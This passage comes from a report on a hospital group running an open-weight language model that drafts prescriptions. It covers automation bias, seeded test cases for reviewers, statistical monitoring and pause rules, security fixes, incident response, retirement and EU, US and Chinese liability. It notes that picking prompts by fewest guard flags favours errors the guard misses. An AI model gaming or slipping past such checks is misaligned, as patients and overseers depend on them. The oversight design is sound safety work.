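Better evidence supports making advice easier to check. People defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to verify. A link to the exact line of the guideline would therefore probably help more than a paragraph of reasoning, although this is inferred from the research and has not been tested. Training may also help. The study of simulated consultations cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model when they have learned how such models work and fail.

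The timing of advice may also matter. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) studied a Kenyan tool that checked clinicians' work automatically at key moments, such as when they recorded a diagnosis or a treatment. According to the report of a later randomised trial, the study covered about 40,000 encounters, and the tool improved clinicians' notes, which in turn reduced diagnostic and treatment errors. Several of the researchers worked for the clinics, and the later trial found no significant benefit to patients. There is therefore some evidence that automatic checking improves clinicians' work, but not yet that it improves patients' health.

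The hospital could also ask doctors to enter their own drug and dose before the draft appears. They would then have their own choice to compare with it, as the Kenyan clinicians did. This would add time to every prescription, so it makes most sense for the drugs that do the most harm when a dose is wrong.

### Testing the hospital's own reviewers

Before launch, the hospital can run a small experiment on a training copy of the record system. Twenty doctors each review 25 drafts, five of which contain a serious error that the guard missed. The software randomly assigns half the doctors to see a message that the automatic checks found no problem, and shows the others only the draft. Each group therefore reviews 50 errors. If doctors without the message catch 70% and those with it catch 30%, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. To distinguish 70% from 60%, the hospital would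 need about 350 errors in each group.

Doctors will probably do better in this experiment than on the ward, because they know they are being tested and one draft in five is wrong. In practice, about one unflagged draft in 500 would be wrong, so doctors would see hundreds of correct drafts before a wrong one. In the mammogram study, ten correct suggestions were enough to establish trust.

Airports face a similar problem, since real weapons are rare in luggage. Their software sometimes adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray and afterwards shows the screener whether they spotted it. The hospital could do the same with invented patients, whose drafts would appear in a doctor's ordinary queue but could never reach a pharmacy. Two drafts a month for each of 200 doctors would yield 400 measurements a month, enough to measure the overall catch rate and compare it across types of error. Doctors should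 agree to this in advance, and the results should be used to improve the system. If individual scores affected their careers, doctors would soon learn to spot the invented patients.

The hospital should use the results to decide what counts as a check. If doctors catch 70% of wrong doses but only 10% of missing blood tests, their approval does little to prevent missing tests. The hospital then needs a coded rule that requires a named test and a date for every drug that needs one.

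## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing the system

Unlike the provider of a hosted model, the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor, repair or retire the copies that other people run. At best it can look for indirect signs. Tse and colleagues suggest these might include abuse of comparable hosted models or problems in publicly posted derivatives.

The hospital group is better placed, at least for its own copy, because it can read every request and switch the assistant off in minutes. But it has to do the monitoring itself, and many institutions don't plan for that. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator, the FDA, had a plan for surveillance after launch.

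### What to record

The American standards agency NIST held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems in use, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulties that came up. It does not estimate how common each one is and offers few solutions, but a hospital will recognise many of the problems.

The record system, the serving software (the program that runs the model) and the guard model each keep their own logs on different machines, so the hospital should give every draft a single number that appears in all three. Besides what the harness already logs, monitoring needs the ward, the patient's age group and language, and any refusal or time-out. It also needs the time between opening a draft and approving it, because a doctor who approves a page of advice in four seconds hasn't read it.

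Logs also put privacy at risk, which was another worry for people at the workshops. Most monitoring needs only counts, so the group can show managers monthly totals and let only the pharmacists who review drafts see the full entries.

Asking users for feedback is a poor substitute. Workshop participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and users at Saint-Luc rated few of the assistant's answers.

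### Re-examining approved drafts

Rao and colleagues also report a shortage of ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare a system's output with, so the hospital has to produce its own. Each month, pharmacists should re-examine 300 approved drafts chosen at random, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each. The sample has to be random because a guard can't refer errors it doesn't detect. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) also recommends hiding the automatic verdict from the reviewers, who might otherwise go along with it.

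Another five hours would be enough to check 100 drafts that are more likely to contain errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted. They found errors in 27.3% of the claims that a second AI judge disputed and in 2.2% of those chosen at random. These percentages seem to represent 3 of 11 claims and 2 of 89, so the true ratio between the error rates could be much smaller, but disagreement between two models is still a sensible way to choose which drafts to check. The hospital should count these drafts separately, because mixing them with the randomly chosen ones would exaggerate the error rate.

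Spending an hour each week reading conversations is also useful. *MATRI* (2026), which describes a multilingual assistant for maternal health, reviewed conversations weekly for missed emergencies, unnecessary escalations and retrieval errors. It used the reviews to find new kinds of failure and deliberately did not calculate a safety rate from them.

### A trigger with numbers

By the earlier estimate, 14 in 10,000 approved drafts contain a serious error, so a sample of 300 contains 0.42 on average. Most months the pharmacists will find none. The hospital needs a rule that takes earlier months into account, because two errors in one month could be chance, but two in each of three months probably wouldn't be.

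Abou Mrad and colleagues propose cumulative-sum charts, which add up departures from expected performance, for tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. The hospital can use a simple version for serious errors:

new score = old score + serious errors found this month − 1, but never below 0

The group pauses the assistant when the score reaches 2. Suppose the score is 0 in January. Two errors in February raise it to 1, one error in March leaves it there, and two in April raise it to 2. Three errors in a single month would also take it from 0 to 2.

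| True rate of serious errors in approved drafts | Average time until a pause |
|---|---|
| 0.14%, as estimated | 75 months |
| 0.28% | 12 months |
| 0.42% | 5 months |
| 1% | Under 2 months |

The rule causes a needless pause about once every six years and detects a collapse quickly, but it is slow to detect a gradual decline. If the error rate doubled, the rule would take a year on average to trigger a pause, and about 170 extra errors would reach patients in that time. Reviewing 300 drafts every two weeks would halve all these times, to six months for detecting a doubling and about three years between needless pauses. For a system that recommends doses, this is probably worth the extra 15 hours of work a month. The table also assumes that pharmacists recognise every serious error, but they will miss some.

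### Other measures

Confirmed errors are too rare to rely on alone. The values below come from the hospital's earlier estimates, and the group should replace them with its own after about three months. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners want such baselines and thresholds but have little guidance on setting them.

| Measure | Normal month | Investigate | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the guard flags | About 575 | Below 500 or above 650 | Any draft passes without a valid label |
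| Drafts whose drug, dose or monitoring doctors change | Set after three months | A change of a third, up or down | Not on this measure alone |
| Errors doctors catch in drafts for invented patients | 120 of 400 | Fewer than 90 | Not on this measure alone |
| Serious errors that wards, pharmacies or patients report later | Few | Every one | A death or serious injury that the advice may have caused |
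| Flags and changes in each patient group | Similar rates | One group at twice the rate of the rest | Serious errors concentrated in one group |

The rate at which doctors change drafts is easy to measure but hard to interpret. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) includes edit and acceptance rates among its proposed measures, and *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), which presents a framework called MedJUDGE, suggests a formal review if people override an AI judge too often, for example more than 15% of the time. A very low rate can be just as worrying. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for coordinating care, calls for immediate review when one part of an AI system almost never rejects another's work. If the hospital's doctors stop changing drafts, the drafts may have improved or the doctors may have stopped reading them, and the invented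 patients help to show which has happened.

The Kenyan clinics' main measure was the "left in red" rate, which *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* defines as the share of visits in which the tool's last check still showed a red alert. They also showed clinicians how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. This encourages clinicians to respond to alerts, but they can also improve their rates by following a wrong alert. The hospital should track how often doctors override serious flags, and have a pharmacist read some of their reasons.

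Differences between patient groups take longest to confirm. If a tenth of the patients are children, the random sample would include about 360 children's drafts a year, with perhaps one serious error among them. The full 1,000 children's drafts a month would produce nearly 60 flags, enough for staff to notice if the number of flags doubled. More flags wouldn't prove that there were more errors, so after a rise the pharmacists would review extra children's drafts.

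### When a fixed system gets worse

A model whose weights never change can still become less accurate, for example if the hospital opens a kidney ward or a laboratory starts reporting in new units. To tell whether the system itself has changed, the team can rerun the same 200 reference cases every month. If the results change, somebody has altered the system, perhaps without realising it. If they stay the same while the fresh sample gets worse, the patients, records or doctors have probably changed. Dolin and colleagues also want separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for falling performance. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn against relying on fixed cases alone, because they can't show how a check performs on current patients.

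### Fixed versions and new ones

Freezing the model version keeps the hospital's test results valid but also preserves known flaws. A hospital that stayed with Kimi K3, for instance, would miss the large drop in false claims that Moonshot reported for K3.1 Pro. But a new version may make different mistakes, so the hospital has to repeat its tests.

A reasonable policy is to consider a new model twice a year and to switch only if it makes fewer serious errors on the hospital's cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new systems directly, on sealed cases not used in development, with assessors who don't know which system wrote each output. Once the team has used the results to revise the system, it needs new cases for a fair test. The team should also keep the old version ready to run and decide in advance what would make it switch back.

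Smaller changes need less work. The starting points below refer to the five tests before launch.

| Change | Start again at | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, fine-tuning or compression | Model alone | Everything |
| New guard model | Model with harness | Misses, false alarms, a new threshold |
| New policy text or threshold | Model with harness | The same, on drafts the team didn't use when writing it |
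| New or revised source document | Realistic local cases, for the drugs it covers | Whether the software finds the new text, and whether an old copy or coded rule contradicts it |
| New serving software | Model alone, with the fixed overnight set | Changed answers, then whether drafts stop when a check fails |
| New record format or laboratory units | Realistic local cases | Missing or misread values |
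| New patient group or task | Model alone | Everything, on cases from that group or task |

People are most likely to underestimate changes to policy text, because they look like routine document edits. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial AI note-takers in which changing only the AI judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The team also shouldn't try 20 wordings of the main model's prompt and keep the one that gets the fewest flags, because that favours prompts whose errors the guard misses.

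### Security fixes

The serving software needs repairs more often than the model does. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the American government's database of software flaws, concerns vLLM, the serving program Saint-Luc uses. For some models, several versions of vLLM ran code that came with the model even when the operator had turned that option off, so a malicious model package could take control of a hospital's machine despite the safe setting. Version 0.18.0 fixed the flaw.

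Installing a fix can also bring in many other changes. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* contains 584 code changes from 270 contributors, and any of those changes might slightly alter the model's answers. The hospital has to weigh the risk of attack against the risk of an untested change, which depends on how an attacker would use the flaw. If the attack requires a malicious model and the hospital loads only one model file, which it has already checked, the fix can wait a week for proper retesting. If an outsider could attack the running server, the hospital should install the fix the same day, run the overnight cases and watch the first drafts closely. If it can't do that, it should disconnect the server and let doctors work without the assistant.

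The hospital may not be told that a fix exists, so a named person should check the release notes and vulnerability databases every week. If a third party hosts the model, the contract should set a deadline for the host to install urgent fixes.

### When something goes wrong

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on the company, which hosts open-weight models. In November 2026 an intruder got in through a flaw in another serving program, SGLang, and could have watched users' requests as one server processed them. NEAR AI cancelled all active sessions and administrators' credentials, took one service offline and repaired every server running the model software. It also carried out a forensic review, contacted the users whose data the intruder had reached and reported the flaw to the SGLang project.

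Most of the hospital's incidents will be less dramatic. Suppose a pharmacist finds that the document library still contains an old page with a dose that is now considered too high. The group could handle it in this order:

1. **Contain the fault.** The pharmacist on duty switches off drafts for that drug, or the whole assistant if the extent is unclear. She doesn't need a manager's permission, but restarting requires two senior people.
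2. **Preserve the records.** The technical team suspends routine deletion of logs and copies the exact weights, policy, documents and settings before anyone repairs them.
3. **Find and tell those affected.** If the page was in use for three weeks and fed 1.5% of drafts, the log will list about 105. Doctors check the patients most at risk that day, correct their prescriptions and explain what happened.
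4. **Report it.** The hospital makes any report the law requires, then warns others who may have the same problem.
5. **Restart.** The team repairs the fault, repeats the relevant tests and reviews every draft for that drug for a week.

The fourth step is difficult. Participants in the NIST workshops didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw, and Rao and colleagues cite research describing the lack of a central body to receive such reports. In this example the fault lies in the hospital's own library, so the developer can do little to fix it. If the model itself had confused two drugs, the hospital should send the developer the exact version and an example without patient details, and post a warning where other users of the model family will see it, such as the model's page on Hugging Face. The hospital should report security flaws privately to the people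 who maintain the software, so that they can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Tse and colleagues call for shared early-warning and incident-response mechanisms, which would spare each hospital from having to work out how to alert everyone else.

During a pause, doctors write the advice themselves. If that takes four minutes longer per patient, the group's 333 daily drafts add 22 hours of work a day, or about 13 minutes for each of 100 doctors on duty. They can manage that for weeks if they still know how to write the advice unaided. Working one day without the assistant every three months would keep them in practice and show whether the paper forms and dose tables are up to date.

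Switching off a single check is riskier than switching off the whole assistant. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise verifying the fallback before disabling a judge that blocks unsafe output. If a faulty guard flags everything, the hospital should stop the assistant's drafts until the guard works again, unless pharmacists can read every draft.

### Retiring the system

The hospital should withdraw the assistant permanently if the serving software no longer supports the model, if nobody on staff can maintain the system, or if repeated pauses show that repairs aren't working. It should also withdraw the assistant if doctors have largely stopped using it, because a little-used system still needs security fixes.

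Leaving a retired system partly running is dangerous. NEAR AI's intruder took the account details of about 100 users from a system behind a chat service that the company had marked for retirement, and reached 18 AI agents on an older platform. On the assistant's last day, the hospital should cancel its access to patient records, shut down the server, and delete the working copies of the logs and any fine-tuned weights. It should keep one encrypted, offline archive of both for as long as a patient could bring a claim, so that investigators can run the same version again. If the group has published a derivative, it can't recall the copies, but it can mark the page as withdrawn and explain why.

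## Who is accountable when the system fails

A harmed patient may ask who was responsible even after the hospital group has retired its assistant. Responsibility can be legal, regulatory or professional. A court can hold someone legally liable and order them to pay compensation. A public authority can fine a company or hospital for breaking its regulatory duties, even if nobody was harmed, but the patient receives none of that money. A medical board can discipline a doctor who fails in her professional responsibility, but no such board licenses the engineers who built the assistant.

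Public bodies may also have to explain their decisions to the people affected, and a decision can count as automated even if a human signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A benefits office whose caseworkers nearly always follow a model's recommendation may be in the same position. In 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month. It held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that handing over an algorithm isn't enough. Handing over an open-weight model's weights wouldn't explain a decision either.

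### A wrong dose

Suppose the hospital group buys its assistant from a local software firm, the integrator, and first uses it in January 2027. A small company had fine-tuned an open-weight model on medical letters. The integrator built the assistant on this derivative and added an open guard model from another supplier.

In April a doctor asks about an 80-kilogram man with a blood clot in his leg. The usual dose of the blood thinner enoxaparin would be 80 mg twice a day, but his kidneys work so poorly that he should get it only once a day. The laboratory renamed its kidney test in March, so the retrieval software finds no result, and the model drafts the usual dose. The draft passes the coded limit because it totals 160 mg a day and the limit is 200 mg. The guard checks the draft against the guideline passage cited in it and finds no violation, because that passage gives the usual dose. The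 doctor approves the draft in nine seconds, although the kidney result is one click away. Four days later the man has a severe bleed and needs a week in intensive care.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's main law on AI. It places most duties on providers, who develop a model or system and supply it under their own name, and some on deployers such as the hospital. Providers must comply wherever they are based if they place a model on the EU market, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

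Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. A developer gets a partial exemption if it uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on using the model. It then doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

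The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model with Inkling's 41 billion active parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 41 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six calculations per active parameter per token. So the largest open-weight models may lose the exemption, while medium-sized ones that a hospital can run will probably keep it.

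Fine-tuning rarely makes a hospital the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. If a hospital fine-tunes a model with three passes over 10,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, it uses 30 million tokens, a millionth of the 30 trillion that the original training might have used.

A hospital can much more easily become the provider of a high-risk system. It does so if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a hospital that bought a chat assistant to summarise letters and then used it to recommend doses could take on all the provider's duties.

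The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to help in such cases. The provider must share technical documents and known weaknesses and allow access for testing, and it can now be fined for refusing. But it owes the hospital none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the product's terms may be enough to do that.

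The same regulation requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how such an agreement would work when an integrator downloads weights from Hugging Face without contacting the developer.

Medical device law largely determines whether the assistant is high-risk. Software that recommends treatment is usually a medical device that an outside body must assess, and National Law Review lists medical devices among the products in which AI can be high-risk. Under certain conditions, a hospital can make a device for its own use without that assessment. That device may then fall outside the high-risk category, although patients face the same danger.

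The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that they did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models.

| EU rules | Apply from | Previous date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Revised product liability | 9 December 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as deciding benefit or asylum claims | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
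| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The postponed rules include those on human oversight. Providers will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Deployers will have to assign oversight to people with enough competence, training, authority and support. They will also have to monitor the system, suspend its use if it becomes dangerous and keep its logs for at least six months. A hospital that gave its doctors nine seconds per draft would struggle to meet the oversight rules.

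None of this will bind the hospital in April 2027. By then, the Act will require it to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the July amendments clarify that it doesn't have to guarantee that staff reach any particular level.

### The new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even when the manufacturer was not careless. It counts software as a product and applies to products first supplied or used after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether it covered standalone software.

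The better reading of the new directive is that the maker of software that picks the wrong dose can be liable, while the publisher of a wrong guideline is not. A manufacturer might argue that the dose was only information. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that printing a harmful health tip about grated horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. The directive's introduction, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, also excludes information such as the content of e-books, but the same passage names providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

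The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the aim is to avoid hampering innovation and research. A volunteer's derivative model is therefore probably exempt. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services is harder to classify, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. A model without public training code may also not count as open-source software.

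A firm that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for the whole product, including any defective component it integrated. The patient can therefore claim from the firm even if the faulty part came from a volunteer who is exempt from liability.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Someone wrongly denied a disability benefit by a faulty system would therefore have to seek another legal remedy, such as an administrative appeal.

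Each member state also has to write the directive into national law, and many are late. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted 13 countries with no significant progress, including France, Belgium and Spain. Hungary wrote the directive into law in 2025. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law passed that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

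If a country is late putting the directive into national law, a patient there might be able to use the new rules against a public hospital that built its own assistant, but not against a private integrator. Until a directive becomes national law, people can sometimes rely on it against the state, but generally not against a private company. In 1986 the Court of Justice let a woman rely on a directive in this way against an English health authority.

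### Following the wrong dose

The table assumes that the patient lives in a country that has transposed the directive.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have known | What the patient would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, tests, published warnings | That the model assumes healthy kidneys when it has no result | It supplied the model commercially, and the model itself was defective |
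| Modifier | Fine-tuning data, tests before and after | That few of its letters concerned kidney patients | It substantially changed the model and supplied it commercially, and the result was defective |
| Guard-model supplier | The guard's training and description | That general guards often misjudge prescriptions | The guard was less safe than people were entitled to expect |
| Integrator | Retrieval, coded rules, handling of missing data | That laboratories rename tests | The whole system was defective |
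| Hospital | The renaming, retesting, time for review | That the new name could break retrieval | In many countries, that it was careless |
| Doctor | The approval | The kidney result | A reasonably careful doctor would have checked it |

In every row the patient also has to show that the failure helped to cause his bleed.

The patient's best claim is against the integrator. A system that recommends a blood thinner without warning that the kidney result is missing is less safe than a patient is entitled to expect. The integrator can't reduce what it owes him by blaming the doctor or the laboratory, because the European Union's directive doesn't allow reductions for a third party's act or omission. The integrator can only try to recover part of the money from them afterwards.

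The rules on evidence also help the patient. Once his claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose its records, and the court must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. He therefore doesn't have to explain how the model produced the figure of 160 mg. The hospital's log would show the empty search result and the nine-second approval.

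National drafts differ on how far these rules go. Faegre Drinker reports that Sweden and Finland dropped the word "excessive", which would make the presumption easier to use. Defendants can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland doesn't plan to allow that defence.

The claim against the developer is weaker. Most models will give the usual dose if they aren't given the patient's kidney result, and the developer can argue that the integrator's design was at fault. The claim would be stronger if the model had received the result and still produced a dose of 160 mg, especially if the developer knew of the weakness.

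Courts judging a product meant to prevent damage have to consider whether it failed to do so. This could count against the guard's supplier, but the guard did compare the draft with its source, as the integrator's policy required. A supplier that advertised its guard as a medication safety check would be at greater risk of liability than one that published a general tool and described its limits.

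If several parties are liable for the same injury, the patient can collect the full amount from any one of them. Suppose his losses are 200,000 euros and a court would divide them equally between the integrator and the modifier. The integrator may have to pay the full amount and then claim 100,000 euros back from the modifier. If the modifier is a small company and the integrator waived that right in their contract, the integrator bears the whole cost.

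National law determines whether a hospital must compensate a patient harmed by someone else's defective product. ESCRS's *Defective equipment and negligence* describes the case of Thomas Dutrueux, a 13-year-old burned by a heated mattress at the University Hospital of Besançon. French law made public hospitals liable for defective equipment even when they were not at fault. In 2011 the Court of Justice allowed France to keep that rule, provided the manufacturer could also be held liable. A French patient may therefore have a claim against the hospital without proving carelessness, while patients in many other countries would have to show that the hospital failed to retest the system after the renaming.

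A hospital that builds its own assistant counts as a manufacturer under the new directive, because the definition includes someone who makes a product for their own use. Public funding probably won't protect it from liability. Litigation Letter's *Public Funding No Defence To Defective Product Liability* reports a Danish case, *Veedfald*, in which a publicly funded hospital made and used a defective product and a kidney transplant failed. In 2001 the Court of Justice rejected the hospital's argument that it had no economic purpose. That ruling applied the 1985 directive, so a hospital could try the argument again under the new one, but it would be unlikely to succeed. Hospitals should include this liability when they compare the cost of building a system with the cost of buying one.

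The doctor's employer usually pays the damages for her mistakes. Her medical board would separately ask whether nine seconds was enough time to review the draft, and it should ask how many drafts she had to approve that day.

### The United States

An American patient would rely mainly on state negligence law. He would have to show that a defendant owed him a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused his injury. Doctors and hospitals clearly owe such a duty. A developer that only posts weights online is further removed from the patient. Under a widely used statement of American product liability law, the maker of a component is liable if the component is itself defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into a defective product.

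There is little case law on AI models. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a chatbot after her teenage son's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed, including one against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling. The mother also accused Google of close involvement in the chatbot's development, and a developer of downloadable weights could deny such involvement in products built with them.

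A developer or integrator might also cite the learned intermediary rule, under which drug companies can meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. That would be a weak defence here, because the assistant never warned the doctor that the kidney result was missing.

Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state also requires health providers to label AI-written messages to patients about their care, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. The invented hospital would therefore not have to label the drafts its doctor approved, however quickly the doctor had read them.

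In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which includes many medical uses. Agencies have to test a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, keep appropriate human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The rules would cover a veterans' hospital but not a private one, and they don't directly entitle an injured patient to compensation.

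Developers of open-weight models face little federal review. In August, MacCarthy wrote in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the administration's voluntary review of AI models apparently excluded open-weight ones, though he acknowledged that little was known about the programme. He objects to this exclusion, arguing that publishing weights is a separate business decision that doesn't make ordinary use of a model any safer. Meta had tested its closed Muse Spark 1.1 and planned to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason for the newer model to face less scrutiny.

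A review of an open-weight model used in hospitals could find that it confuses two drugs. The usual objection is that such reviews are pointless because anyone can remove the model's safeguards. That is a good reason not to rely on a review to stop criminals, but the findings would still be useful to hospitals that mostly use the model as released.

### China

By June 2025, more than 830 Chinese hospitals had installed DeepSeek on their own systems. Wang and Zhou, in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, expect hospitals and doctors to be liable for a resulting misdiagnosis more often than the developer. Under China's Civil Code, a hospital pays for treatment injuries if it or its staff were at fault. If a defective drug or medical device causes the injury, the patient can claim from either the producer or the hospital. Wang and Zhou don't rule out such product claims, but because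 Chinese rules allow AI only to assist doctors, the usual question will be whether the doctor acted reasonably.

Wang and Zhou propose that courts compare a doctor who uses AI with a reasonable doctor and leave her free to reject the AI's advice. Otherwise, doctors might follow bad advice just to protect themselves. This is legal theory, and Wang and Zhou leave the study of actual disputes to later research. They also warn that hospitals using DeepSeek may be liable if they fail to obtain patients' informed consent.

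China has a stricter rule on prescriptions. A 2022 national regulation on online care forbids using AI to generate them automatically, and Hunan province repeated the ban in a 2025 pharmacy notice. Wang and Zhou advise hospitals to follow the same rule. The invented assistant writes only drafts, but a Chinese hospital would have reason to worry if a doctor approved them in nine seconds.

China's approach to developers relies partly on guidance. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the standards committee behind the country's AI safety governance framework, wants developers and open-source communities to set clearer rules on disclosing risks, prohibited uses and security duties. Clearer rules could give hospitals better information, but a recommendation doesn't give an injured patient a legal claim.

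### What licences disclaim and restrict

Most open-weight licences are written to leave the risk with the user. Apache 2.0, which covers Inkling and gpt-oss-safeguard, offers the files "as is", without warranties, and excludes the developer's liability as far as the law allows. These terms may stop the integrator from suing the developer for the integrator's own losses. They don't bind the patient, who never agreed to them, and the European Union's directive bars any contract from limiting what a manufacturer owes an injured person.

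Some licences also restrict use. Meta's terms for Llama, for instance, prohibit the unlicensed practice of medicine. Normally only the developer can enforce such terms, but it can't see who breaks them.

The restrictions also get lost as people modify and reuse models. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced licences from models on Hugging Face to software on GitHub. In 35.5% of the cases where an application used a model, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions in the model's licence. A hospital that reads only the last licence in the chain may therefore unknowingly break an earlier one. It should ask the integrator for the licence of every model that its own was built from.

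### Who should bear the cost

The case for making deployers liable is that they decide how to use the model. Only the hospital and its integrator could have noticed that the laboratory had renamed a test. If developers had to pay for every bad use of a model they gave away, universities and small companies might stop publishing models, and hospitals would have fewer to choose from.

But hospitals are badly placed to find flaws in the model itself. If 1,000 hospitals each spend 150 pharmacist hours testing for the same weakness, they spend 150,000 hours in total on something the developer might have found once. A developer that never pays for the harm such flaws cause also has less reason to look for them.

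European politicians disagree about whether to strengthen AI liability law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want such rules revived. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compares AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, whom nobody would excuse. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replies that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

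The charger comparison fits a finished medical assistant better than a general model, which others can put to thousands of uses its developer never planned. Kokalari's answer is also incomplete, because the Act's fines don't compensate patients and its high-risk rules are not yet in force. The new product liability rules fill much of that gap for physical injuries but do little for someone who loses a benefit or a job, so the case for new legislation is strongest there. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Socialist member Brando Benifei also discuss the difficulty of dividing responsibility along the supply chain.

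Shared liability is the most convincing approach, provided that the patient doesn't have to work out each party's share. He should be able to claim the full amount from any liable company or hospital he can find, and the liable parties should then divide the bill according to what each controlled. But the party that is easiest to find may end up paying for everyone. A small integrator in Lyon has little hope of recovering money from an anonymous modifier or a developer on another continent, so it needs insurance and should choose suppliers it can identify.

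The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A rule that doctors are always responsible would put them in this position, especially since reviewers miss many errors that look plausible.

### Whether a harness shifts responsibility

Building a harness brings some responsibility, because whoever writes its coded rules and guard policy has to answer for them. Their records are also evidence that they knew about the dangers, so a cautious lawyer might even advise a firm to leave out a check that could fail.

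Advising an integrator to leave out a guard would usually be a mistake. The integrator is liable for a defective system with or without one, and leaving out an affordable guard could itself be evidence of a defect. By the earlier estimate, the output check cuts the errors reaching patients from 30 a month to 14. If one in ten injures someone and the average claim is 50,000 euros, expected claims fall from 150,000 to 70,000 euros a month. The check would cancel that saving only if it caused a lot of new harm, for example by delaying urgent treatment.

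A hospital that adds its own guard to a purchased system probably doesn't become its manufacturer. To become one under the directive's general test, the hospital would have to change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen, and create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. An extra check that only flags drafts is unlikely to meet that test. The hospital might meet it by replacing the integrator's guard with a weaker one or extending the assistant to children's doses.

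A harness doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility for defects in the model. But the more the integrator changes the model's inputs and instructions, the harder it is to prove that an error came from the original weights. Keeping the exact model version and repeating the request without the harness makes this easier to prove.

### A responsibility table

The hospital can agree most of this with its suppliers before launch. Each task should have one named owner, because members of a committee can easily assume that somebody else is checking. The table makes it more likely that somebody will prevent an injury, but it can't change what a patient is entitled to claim.

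| Task | Owner | Evidence to keep | What to agree in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model and version | Hospital's head of IT | File hash, test results, every licence in the chain | The integrator announces any change of model |
| Fine-tuning or compressing the model | Integrator's technical lead | Tests before and after | Who counts as provider and manufacturer afterwards |
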